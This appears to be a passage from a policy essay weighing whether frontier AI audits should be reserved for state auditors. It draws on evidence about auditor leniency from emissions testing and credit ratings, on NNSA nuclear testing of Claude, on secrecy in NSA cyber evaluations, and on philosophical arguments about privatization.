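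A driver whose car failed the test was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The test cost at most about $27, but a regular customer could spend thousands of dollars a year on servicing and repairs, so garages had a financial reason to pass cars that should have failed. State supervision did not remove this incentive. In 2010 officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109.

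Earlier research found a much larger problem in California. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) concluded that drivers could generally give garages an incentive to help them pass. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) reported that inspectors at private garages cut the share of failing cars from about 40% to about 20%.

This comparison doesn't prove that state inspection stations are stricter than private ones, because it did not include any state stations. The 40% comes from about 2,500 random roadside checks a year, which state officials used to evaluate the program. Drivers who failed faced no penalty, so the checks show what inspectors find when nobody has a stake in the result, but not how state employees would behave if they regularly had to fail annoyed motorists.

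The private garages also varied in strictness. Chain stores such as Sears failed more cars than independent garages. Garages with many inspectors, where each inspector gained less from pleasing a customer, also failed more cars. Dealers were no more lenient than the roadside officials on newer cars, whose repairs were under warranty. Hubbard estimates that failing one more car a month would eventually reduce a typical garage's profit by about $47 a month, which gives an estimate of how much an auditor can lose by being honest.

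California still uses roadside checks. About 14% of cars failed them in 2024–2025, according to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair, though some of these cars may have deteriorated since their last official test. The state also compares garages with each other. In 2023 the program could have prevented 48 more tons of pollution a day if every garage had been as effective as the best ones, according to another bureau report. If the state had been the only tester, it would not have had these better garages to compare itself with.

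### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings may be a closer comparison to AI audits, because a few agencies judged complicated new products for a small number of rich clients. Banks built securities out of mortgages and paid the agencies to rate them, and many top-rated securities collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Bad forecasts of house prices contributed to the ratings, so an agency with no conflict of interest might have made some of the same mistakes.

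But the conflict probably mattered. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had staff who understood the risks better than its official ratings reflected.

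Competition among bond-rating agencies does not seem to have made ratings stricter. Becker and Milbourn, whom Bennett and colleagues cite, found that ratings became more generous after a third agency entered the market. Another study, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, who, unlike the companies selling the bonds, lose money if a rating is too generous. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

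### Few developers and unsettled standards

AI auditors may depend on their clients even more than factory auditors do. In the Gujarat trial, dozens of audit firms audited hundreds of factories, whereas an auditor of frontier AI may have five or six potential clients in the world. Many AI assessors are also small, which makes them vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Losing one client could force such an organization to close.

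A developer may want more from an audit than a certificate. Hubbard points out that a driver gets little or no personal benefit from an emissions test. An AI developer, however, would like to know if an attacker can steal its model. It may want a strict auditor for some risks, as long as the auditor reports in private. Developers are probably most tempted to choose a lenient auditor when the result could delay a release or become public.

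Frontier developers also attract more attention than garages do. Journalists, rivals and academics can test a public model themselves, and a glaring mistake by its auditor might become news. This makes a bad audit more likely to be detected, though it doesn't help much with models that a company uses only internally.

Unsettled standards are a bigger obstacle to applying the Gujarat results. There, the auditor and the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same procedures, and compared the readings with a numerical limit. If two AI auditors disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, one of them may have been lenient, or may just have tried different questions. AI does have one advantage, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model for someone to retest months later, whereas past emissions can't be measured again.

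Suppose rechecks catch only half of lenient AI audits because the standards are vague. Rechecking 20% of audits then gives a 10% chance of detection, and the auditor in the earlier example would face an average loss of $6 million, less than the $10 million cost of honesty. It would also be harder to pay auditors for accuracy. With no agreed right answer, an auditor whose pay depended on matching a second team might learn to guess what that team would say.

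Changing standards create another opportunity for manipulation. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* examined what happened when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. AI standards are likely to change much more often than emissions limits, giving auditors many chances to adjust their methods until the client passes.

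AI auditors are probably biased toward leniency when developers choose and pay them. But the studies of factories and garages are a poor guide to the size of this bias, and there is no comparable trial in AI.

### Removing the conflict without excluding private auditors

The case for excluding private auditors is weaker if a government can remove their conflict of interest. Several remedies each target a different part of the argument.

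| Remedy | What it changes | Main remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer no longer chooses the auditor | Few auditors may have the right skills |
| Pooled fees | The developer no longer pays the auditor directly | The developer can offer other rewards |
| Public appointment | The auditor's next job depends on a public body | The public body may want a lenient result |
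| Auditor of auditors | Somebody is more likely to catch a lenient audit | Rechecks need access and a clear standard |
| Mandatory insurance | The organization judging the risk shares the losses | The largest losses exceed what an insurer can pay |

#### Assignment and payment

Random assignment brings *d* close to zero because a developer cannot replace an auditor for failing its model. This was practical in Gujarat, where many firms could do much the same work. If only four groups can test whether a model helps people design pathogens, a lottery among all auditors might assign experts on cyberattacks instead. The government could hold a separate lottery for each specialty, but a developer might then try to stay on friendly terms with all four.

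Pooling fees would stop developers from paying their auditors directly. An AI clearinghouse could charge each developer a fee based on its size and pay auditors at a fixed rate. Contributions would probably need to be compulsory, since a developer could otherwise withdraw after a bad report. The fees might also be high; the Gujarat fund paid nearly twice the market price for an audit because the market price was too low for honest work. Pooling would not prevent a developer from rewarding a friendly auditor with a consulting contract or a well-paid job, so the clearinghouse would also need rules against those.

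One option Stein and colleagues suggest is for public officials to appoint auditors. An auditor's next job would then depend on officials instead of the developer, but the officials may also prefer an auditor who works quickly and finds little.

A license alone does not achieve the same thing. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under the current IVO proposals, developers would typically still select and pay the licensed organization. Under OpenAI's 2026 proposal, developers would also hire their own auditor, but without the conflict-of-interest and financial-independence rules that would apply to government-licensed evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, and Ball wrote his proposal as a fellow there.

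Fathom also leaves open whether there should be one IVO or several competing ones. A single private IVO would not face the competition on leniency that Bennett and colleagues found among garages, because developers could not switch to another auditor. Advocates of excluding private auditors therefore cannot treat evidence against competition as evidence for state auditors. A private monopoly would have other problems, including a weak incentive to improve its tests, but a state monopoly could have them too.

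#### Checking the auditors

In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 put the accountants who audit public companies under a private nonprofit board, which decides who may do these audits, investigates auditors and imposes fines. This makes misconduct more likely to be detected and the consequences worse for the accountant, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a stronger measure, compulsory rotation of auditors, which Congress did not adopt.

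A public institute such as CAISI could rerun a random sample of private AI evaluations, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. It would need the same access as the original auditor and a written standard specific enough to distinguish leniency from honest disagreement. Testers would therefore have to record how many attempts they made, what tools they used and what result would have counted as a failure.

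Advocates of excluding private auditors have some grounds to object that governments never adopt these remedies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, even after the accounting scandals and the financial crisis. But companies that can block random assignment can presumably also fight a state monopoly, since it would take away their choice of auditor too.

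### Mandatory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to IVOs. The insurer would assess a developer's risk and have its own capital at stake, rather than earn a fee whatever happens. If it underestimated the risk, it would charge too little and then have to pay the victims.

Insurers might also make developers safer. In a blog post for LawAI, the same institute, an employee of an AI insurance company argues that insurers gain from reducing risk because lower premiums attract customers and fewer accidents mean fewer payouts. Some car insurers therefore offer safety training or monitor how their customers drive. An AI insurer could similarly require better security before covering a developer, and send its own auditor to check.

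But insurance depends on liability. If the law protects a developer from lawsuits over misuse, as in Ball's scheme, the insurer has little reason to worry about misuse. Ball would let legislators limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage, which would leave some room for insurance. But he has other doubts about relying on lawsuits, because only about half of the compensation defendants pay reaches victims, and because unpredictable liability in the 1980s made insurance expensive or unavailable for makers of vaccines and airplanes. Requiring developers to buy insurance would amount to a ban on releasing models if nobody would sell it to them.

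Insurers also often cannot see which AI models their customers use, how customers govern them, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. It recommends licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would give insurers better evidence. Insurers would therefore still need auditors, though insurance may change who hires them.

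Insurers also compete for customers. An insurer that ignores the risk of a rare catastrophe can charge less than its rivals and look more profitable for years. Even a careful insurer has limited capital. If its policy pays at most $1 billion, it has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more capital through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it as collateral, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a specified AI catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money. Regulators could require each frontier developer to have a minimum amount of this cover to get a license.

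Trout (2024) would make the government the insurer. Developers above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay fees that reflected their risk, giving them a reason to reduce it. To measure that risk well, the government would have to judge evidence about each developer, though private auditors could supply some of it. But Trout acknowledges that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future.

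### What the Gujarat trial implies for exclusion

The auditors in the Gujarat trial stayed private throughout, yet false reports of compliance fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Replacing them with perfect state auditors could have removed at most the remaining five or so percentage points in that setting. This seriously weakens the advocate's claim that excluding private auditors achieves something that supervising them cannot.

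The trial doesn't refute the claim, though. Duflo and colleagues did not include factories with state-employed auditors, so nobody knows how those auditors would have compared. Some bias also survived the reforms. Auditors still placed 39% of their particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors and factories might have found ways around the new rules with more time.

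The trial also supports part of what the advocate wants. Factories lost the freedom to choose their auditor, and the reform worked alongside a regulator that could cut off their electricity. But the coercion applied to the audited companies. No auditor lost the right to work in the industry, and those without a contract under the new system could keep selling audits to other factories.

The best reply from advocates of state-only auditing is that there are few frontier developers. Rechecking a fifth of the readings in Gujarat was much cheaper than having officials do every audit. But if a country has only six frontier developers, a government that can recheck private audits properly may be able to audit all six itself. Employing one good team might even be simpler than running a lottery, a payment fund and a second team of checkers.

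This conflict of interest is a reasonable argument for a public auditor, and perhaps for giving only its findings legal effect. But under that rule, the government gains little by also forbidding private audits, because a report from a lenient private auditor would not help a developer get a model approved.

Testers whom developers neither choose nor pay also don't have this conflict of interest. For example, a university laboratory that uses its own money to test a public chatbot has no client to lose.

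## Secret information and severe risk as grounds for state auditors

Even a university laboratory with no clients would have trouble determining whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It can count how often the model refuses to answer, but when the model does answer, the laboratory may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, because the correct one is classified.

Advocates of state auditing can argue that tests like this need secrets that private auditors should not hold. Besides classified weapons knowledge, an auditor might need a model's weights, which a thief could copy and run without safeguards. A test of a model's hacking skill might also reveal unpatched flaws in real software. Anyone who holds such material could leak it, and the state already has secure networks and background checks.

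Random assignment and pooled fees do not address the risk of leaks, since an auditor who is independent of the developer can still disclose secrets. However, this argument for state auditors applies only to audits that use secret material.

### Restricted Data

American law is strictest about nuclear secrets. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects "Restricted Data", which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Restricted Data excludes anything the government has declassified.

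Most secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them, but the government reads the Atomic Energy Act as making Restricted Data "born secret", or classified from the moment it exists. On that reading, a physicist who works out a nuclear weapon design from library books has created Restricted Data, even if no official has ever seen it.

Under the act, officials and contractors may share such information only with people who need it for their work and have the right security clearance, meaning permission to see classified material after a background investigation. Knowing the information is not in itself a crime, but anyone who passes it on with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for up to ten years, or for up to life if they intend that result.

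A private evaluator without a clearance can therefore ask a model about nuclear weapons and publish the refusal rate. Grading the answers is much harder, because a cleared scientist who told her which ones were right might reveal Restricted Data. Publishing a correct answer could also get her into legal trouble, although the limits of the law are unclear. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment.

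### The nuclear tests of Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, avoided this problem by testing Anthropic's Claude models in a top secret environment, beginning in April 2024. This meant that nobody had to give the secrets to the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts looked for ways that people could misuse the models to develop weapons. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in such an environment before.

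After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, written at a classification level that let Anthropic's team read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. The NNSA could not share all its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

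Those figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. Real traffic presumably contains a far larger share of harmless conversations, so a test with relatively few of them is weak evidence of how often the classifier will flag innocent users. In use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

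Outsiders can do this kind of checking because Anthropic published the classifier's results. Its account gives no results from the NNSA's year of testing.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless. But a model might combine public papers into information the government keeps classified, much as the *Progressive* article did, and only someone who knows the secrets can check whether it has.

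The NNSA's monopoly in this project covered only the classified knowledge. Anthropic supplied the model, built the safeguard and decided what to release.

The public also knows little about what the NNSA is supposed to do next. An October 2024 White House memorandum directed the agency to develop rapid nuclear tests for AI models. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) welcomed the memorandum as a landmark. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the 2024 memorandum. Its public text contains no instruction to test models for nuclear risk, but it promises a classified annex, which may contain one.

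### Nine auditing regimes

Stein and colleagues made the main study of when governments do such work themselves. Eight of their nine cases are American and the ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. They rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors, using public data as rough proxies:

- Risk uncertainty: the length of the relevant international technical standards, and the share still in development.
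- Harm to outsiders: the likelihood and impact of a related disaster in Britain's National Risk Register.
- Verification cost: how invasive the tests are. Testing a product in real use costs more than simulating it.
- Information sensitivity: the strictest secrecy rules that apply to the product.
- Market concentration: how far a few companies dominate the industry.
- Skill specificity: the salary of someone with the auditor's skills.
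- Public salience: the number of Google News results about the industry's risks.

In the study, an audit is "critical" when the first four factors are high. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with critical audits and concentrated markets. The table below shows three of the ratings from the study's appendix and how many of the three audit steps (developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it) involve a public body.

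| Regime | Information sensitivity | Harm to outsiders | Verification cost | Steps with a public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | High | Medium | 3 |
| Aircraft | High | Medium | High | 3 |
| Medical devices | Low | High | High | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Medium | Low | Medium | 3 |
| Cybersecurity of defense contractors | High | Medium | Low | 2 |
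| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | High | Low | 1 |
| Radio devices | High | Low | Medium | 1 |
| Company accounts | Medium | Low | Medium | 1 |
| Credit ratings | Medium | Low | Low | 1 |

Secrecy alone is a poor predictor of public involvement in auditing. Five regimes involve highly sensitive information, but public bodies take part in all three steps in only two of them. For power grids and radio devices, they only help to develop the audit. Medical devices involve the least sensitive information, yet public bodies take part in all three steps. Verification cost is a better predictor, because public bodies take part in all three steps in both high-cost regimes and in none of the three low-cost ones. The study therefore supports public auditing more strongly where verification is costly than where information is sensitive.

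Nine cases are too few to establish either pattern firmly, and Stein and colleagues admit that their cut-offs between low, medium and high are somewhat arbitrary. They did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. They assumed that a regime works well when its auditors suit the industry, and looked at which auditors different industries have. But a regime can exist for years without working. One of the nine covers the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

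#### The three-step test

Stein and colleagues turn their findings into a test for governments:

1. Is the audit critical? If so, it needs a public body or an auditor whom a public body appoints. A developer should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the tests are standardized.
2. Who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them? A large number of audits favors private auditors, as long as they don't need sensitive information.
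3. Which auditors have the combination of independence and capacity that the first two answers call for?

The answer for AI depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is, so two officials could apply the same test and reach opposite conclusions. On a scale from 1 to 3, the study's average score for advanced AI could range from 1.7 to 2.86. The low end is below the score for power grid cybersecurity, where public bodies only help to develop the audit, and the high end is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity.

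Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern national security, examine a model's inner workings and use sensitive information. Public bodies could perhaps work in teams with publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Stein and colleagues also suggest requiring security clearances for auditors who examine the inner workings of highly capable models. Private auditors could still take part under these proposals.

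Severe risk by itself does not show that non-state auditors should be excluded. If a model could help kill a million people, a leaked test might teach someone how, but a lone auditor might also miss the danger. Both mistakes become worse as the possible death toll rises.

### Private auditors with security clearances

Many people outside government already hold security clearances. Private contractors run the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, so most of the scientists who work with the country's most sensitive Restricted Data are not government employees. A rule that only government employees could test AI models for nuclear risks would exclude many of the people best qualified to do it.

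The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for the government's classified cyber tests. Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by the nonprofit MITRE, would serve as outside assessors, and officials would still make the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The main weakness is that they depend on the agencies whose work they would check, and may be reluctant to embarrass them.

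Both contractors and government employees have disclosed state secrets. Edward Snowden worked for the contractor Booz Allen when he took secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, and Aldrich Ames, who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, was a CIA officer. Limiting how many people have access, and monitoring what they copy, is probably more useful than excluding contractors.

Clearances have a serious drawback for private auditors, which cannot apply for them on their own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor them, usually for a particular piece of work. Clearances are also generally limited to American citizens, which rules out many AI researchers and would be a problem for a London group such as Apollo Research. Officials who disliked an auditor's last report could decline to sponsor that auditor again. A clearance requirement could therefore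 create a state monopoly without a law establishing one, unless the government published its criteria and let rejected auditors appeal.

### Weights and software flaws

Developers already hold the weights of their own models, and their engineers can work with those weights without a government clearance. If a state auditor takes a copy, the weights can be stolen from one more place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* raises a similar worry about linking AI developers to the NNSA. Nuclear weapons systems run on isolated networks, but much of the research around them takes place on less protected ones.

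The danger of theft is therefore a reason to make few copies of the weights. Officials and private auditors can both be required to examine them on the developer's own secure computers. If the developer's security is poor, keeping auditors out won't stop a foreign spy from getting in. The danger of theft is also no reason to keep private auditors away from open models, since anyone can download their weights.

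A software flaw is different because it loses much of its danger once people install a fix. Private researchers have reported flaws to software makers in confidence for decades. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on such cooperation. It sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and willing companies find flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes.

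The state can also mishandle secret knowledge of software flaws. The NSA protects American computers but also breaks into foreign ones, which gives it a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use until its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked. In 2017 hackers used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. A private auditor with no interest in spying would have had less reason to keep the flaw secret.

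### Checking a secret audit

Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides whether a model's hacking abilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The tests and threshold for that decision are classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order does not authorize compulsory licensing.

The government had good reason to hide the test questions, because if they became public, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model would then pass without being any safer. But its secrecy went well beyond the questions. The framework for companies was unclassified, yet an official told Axios that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it, and Forlini (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026)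 reported that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. A list of participating companies seems unlikely to help anyone attack a computer network.

Secrecy also hid some questionable choices, which became public only because people familiar with the framework talked to a reporter. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excluded open models and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The Federation of American Scientists adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes.

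In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), secrecy protected an agency that had done poor work. Three civilians died in the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. When their widows sued, the government refused to hand over the accident report, saying that its release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. Decades later, after the Air Force had declassified it, the report turned out to describe a failure to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires, and to contain very little about the secret equipment.

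A state AI auditor could use secrecy to hide weak testing in the same way. If it approved a model after asking 20 easy questions and classified everything about the test, the public would see the same announcement as after a thorough test. The agency could publish the number of questions, the number of attempts at each and the refusal rate without revealing any answers. A second team with security clearance could regrade a sample of the answers and publish how often it disagreed with the original grades.

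### Which audits need secrets

The argument from secrecy is strongest for grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons, and it also applies to tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks that draw on classified intelligence. It does not apply to counting refusals, reviewing incident reports or checking whether staff followed a company's safety policy. Auditors may see trade secrets in some of this work, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement can protect those.

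The argument supports restricting access for the audits it covers, but access should depend on clearance and need, so that private auditors can qualify. For nuclear secrets, the Atomic Energy Act already restricts access, so the government would not need a new law to keep uncleared auditors out.

Secret information also provides some support for giving legal effect only to the state's decisions. Whoever decides whether a model is too dangerous to release should be able to see the evidence, and some of that evidence may be classified. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization without clearances would have to judge nuclear risk from whatever summary the government gave it. That is a good reason to let a public body with full access make the final decision about this risk, though a cleared private organization could still advise that body.

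The need for secrecy gives almost no support to an activity ban, because a private test of a public chatbot uses no secret information. Such a test can even help the people who have that information. If the university laboratory discovers that a model has stopped refusing questions about nuclear weapons, it can't tell how dangerous the answers are, but it can report the problem to the NNSA, which can assess the danger.

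## Public authority and democratic legitimacy

Nobody elects the staff of a private laboratory to choose the risks that everyone else must live with, so someone could object to letting it decide which AI models go on sale. This objection would apply even if the laboratory caught more dangerous models than any government does, took no money from developers and had never leaked a secret.

One objection to private AI auditing is that some acts are legitimate only when public officials do them in everyone's name. Better test results would not answer this objection. Most people think this way about sentencing criminals, and would object to a private company handing out prison terms even if its verdicts were more accurate than a court's. The same may be true of some parts of AI auditing but not others.

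### Kant and the private will

The idea owes most to Immanuel Kant, who held that people are free only if they are not subject to someone else's private will. Suppose two farmers in a place with no courts disagree about where their land meets. The stronger one builds a fence where he believes the boundary lies, and his neighbor has to live with it. For a Kantian this is wrong even if the fence is in the right place, because nobody made one farmer the judge of the other. Only an authority that acts for both can settle their rights.

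Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke think people have rights before any state exists. They treat the state as a tool for protecting those rights, so they can accept a private company that does the job better. The Israeli legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel reject this approach in *Reclaiming the Public* (2024), as does the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli in *The Privatized State* (2020). The American law professor Alexander Volokh sets out both books' arguments at length in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026) before rejecting them.

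Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Inherently Public Goods*, a chapter of their book, argue that private bodies cannot provide certain goods even in principle. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The value of some goods depends on who provides them. When a court jails a burglar, it condemns the burglary on behalf of the community. If the victim's brother locks the burglar in an identical cell for the same two years, he has kidnapped him.
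2. To act on the community's behalf, people must defer to the community's view of the task instead of following their own.
3. Laws leave a lot unsaid, so officials have to work out that view together, in a shared practice that politicians can redirect.
4. Private organizations have their own goals, and their contracts give them a right to be left alone within certain limits.
5. Therefore, private organizations cannot provide these goods.

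Dorfman and Harel's main examples are punishment and war. AI testing does not look much like either, because reporting a test result does not condemn anyone. If a model explains how to make a nerve agent in 12 out of 100 attempts, that result is equally useful whether a civil servant or a graduate student typed the questions. For services outside this special category, they think privatization reduces citizens' control and shared responsibility, a loss that a government may sometimes accept.

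Cordelli's argument is broader and applies to any decision that changes people's rights and duties, including the many that officials make when a law is vague. Those officials could impose their private will as easily as the farmer did. To avoid this, they need democratic authorization, and they must act for public reasons and carry out a will that citizens share. The argument covers an official approval that a developer needs before it can sell a model, since the approval clearly changes the developer's duties, but it does not cover a university's report on the same model.

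### Israel's private prison

The Supreme Court of Israel's decision in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009) is the clearest legal application of this kind of argument. A 2004 law provided for Israel's first private prison, which a company would build and run for profit. Human rights lawyers challenged the law, arguing that a private prison might treat its inmates worse and that, in any case, the state had no right to hand over its powers of imprisonment.

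The Supreme Court of Israel struck the law down by eight votes to one, according to JURIST's *Israel Supreme Court bans for-profit prisons* (2009). It held that the transfer of power itself violated the prisoners' rights. Depriving someone of liberty is justified only if it serves an essential public interest, and a company running a prison for profit has another interest. The court doubted that the fear of worse treatment was enough to overturn a law, since nobody could be certain it would happen. The court's president, Dorit Beinisch, did not deny that private prisons might save money, according to The Nation's *A Blow to Privatization in Israel (and Perhaps Beyond)*.

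Critics replied that the ruling depends on facts. Medina argues in *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization* that the court relied on assumptions it never tested about how profit-making companies behave. Volokh objects that the court compared an ideal civil servant with a greedy contractor, although some public guards care only about their wages and some contractors are former prison officials who want to do a good job. American courts instead give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as other prisoners and then ask whether the prison respected those rights.

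Even if the Israeli court was right about private prisons, its ruling has limited consequences for AI auditors, who read records and question models but don't search people, isolate them or use force as prison staff can. A company with the power to seize a developer's computers would be closer to a private prison. The ruling also restricts which powers a state may delegate, such as the power to imprison people. Private people can already question a chatbot without any delegated power, so a government that wanted to stop them would need another argument.

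### Can a legislature authorize private auditors?

One reply to Cordelli is that voters elect Congress, so if it passes a law giving private auditors a role, the public has authorized them and nobody is imposing a private will.

Cordelli has two answers. The first is that people who receive power must use it for the right reasons, as well as being authorized to use it. Cordelli's example is WorkOpts, a company that ran welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and find jobs for at least 10% of them, while its parent company demanded an 8% profit. WorkOpts met its contract targets, but its caseworkers had far less time for each person. Cordelli concludes that its managers were not really acting in the government's name, since they read the contract with the profit target in mind. An auditor paid a fixed fee could similarly run every test that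 the law requires and no others.

The second answer is that a democratic people cannot validly vote away its ability to govern itself. Cordelli thinks widespread privatization does this gradually:

- A government that stops doing a job loses the people who understand it, and eventually has to hire contractors to supervise its contractors.
- Citizens find it harder to see what is being done for them, and pay less attention.
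- Companies that live on public contracts have more reason to spend money on politics.

A few contracts may do no harm. Past some threshold, though, Cordelli thinks each further contract can be wrong whatever service it covers.

The first of these dangers seems real in AI. If CAISI, the American government's testing center, only licensed auditors, its staff might lose the ability to tell a good audit from a bad one. An evaluation that missed a serious flaw looks just like a good evaluation of a safe model, so officials would probably need to run some tests themselves to tell them apart. Volokh thinks this worry is exaggerated, because people can judge house painters without knowing how to paint, but a badly painted wall is much easier to spot than a bad evaluation. The danger is a strong reason for the government to employ its own testers, but not to exclude private laboratories, since the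 government can keep its skills by continuing to test alongside them.

Volokh's main reply is that a government can attach public duties to private work. It could require an auditor to open its records, hold hearings and accept instructions from officials, and firms that disliked the terms would not have to apply. Dorfman and Harel call the idea of a firm that meets all their conditions "fantastic", and Cordelli says such a firm would no longer be private in the sense that matters. Volokh answers with an imaginary company, Rent-a-Bureaucrat, which trains civil servants cheaply, supplies them to agencies and keeps part of their pay as profit. The workers wear the agency's uniform and follow its orders. Under both theories, these workers seem to count as public officials, even though they work for a company with shareholders.

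If so, Cordelli, Dorfman and Harel have an argument against unaccountable auditors, and a legislature could answer much of it with stricter licenses. Independence is also a problem for them. An AI auditor should be able to fail a model that the president wants released, but Dorfman and Harel normally expect public officials to accept political direction. They make an exception for agencies that the public has deliberately shielded from politicians, such as election commissions. Volokh points out that a legislature might shield a private contractor for the same reason.

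### Nozick on unreliable procedures

Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, derived a kind of state monopoly without assuming that anyone can act in everyone's name. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined competing protection firms, much like Molinari's, one of which comes to dominate an area. A few independent people still enforce their own rights. One of them might decide by reading tea leaves that a client of the dominant firm is a thief, and set out to punish him.

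Nozick argued that the firm may stop others from punishing its clients through procedures that it finds unreliable or knows too little about. Everyone has this right, but only the strongest firm can consistently enforce it, so that firm gains a near-monopoly. It must then compensate the independents for the disadvantage of no longer being able to defend themselves in their own way, and the cheapest way to do this may be to protect them too. Nozick applied the same principle to other risks, such as driving with epilepsy. A community may forbid someone with epilepsy from driving, but it should make up for the resulting disadvantages, perhaps by paying for taxis.

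Nozick's principle gives only limited support to a ban on unreliable auditors, because an auditor doesn't punish anyone. The danger to the public comes when a developer releases a model on the basis of an unreliable audit. The government can remove that danger by forbidding the release, without forbidding the audit.

The principle also applies only to procedures that are unreliable or unknown. Once a private auditor has shown that its methods work, the principle no longer justifies stopping that auditor. Nozick expected the dominant firm to publish a list of the procedures it accepted, which resembles licensing more than a state monopoly.

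Compensation would make a ban on private auditors more expensive. If a small developer could no longer use a cheap private auditor, the state might owe it an acceptable audit at no higher price. The state's own auditors would also be open to challenge. Nozick gave the dominant firm no rights that other people lack, so a developer could object on the same grounds to a state test with too many false alarms, although it would probably lose.

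### Inherently governmental functions

In the United States, the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The category includes work that requires value judgments in making decisions for the government, but it normally excludes gathering information and advising officials. A 2011 policy letter from the White House budget office lists examples, including approving federal licenses and inspections.

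By this definition, CAISI could hire a contractor to test a model and recommend a decision. If the law required federal approval before release, that approval would have to come from an official.

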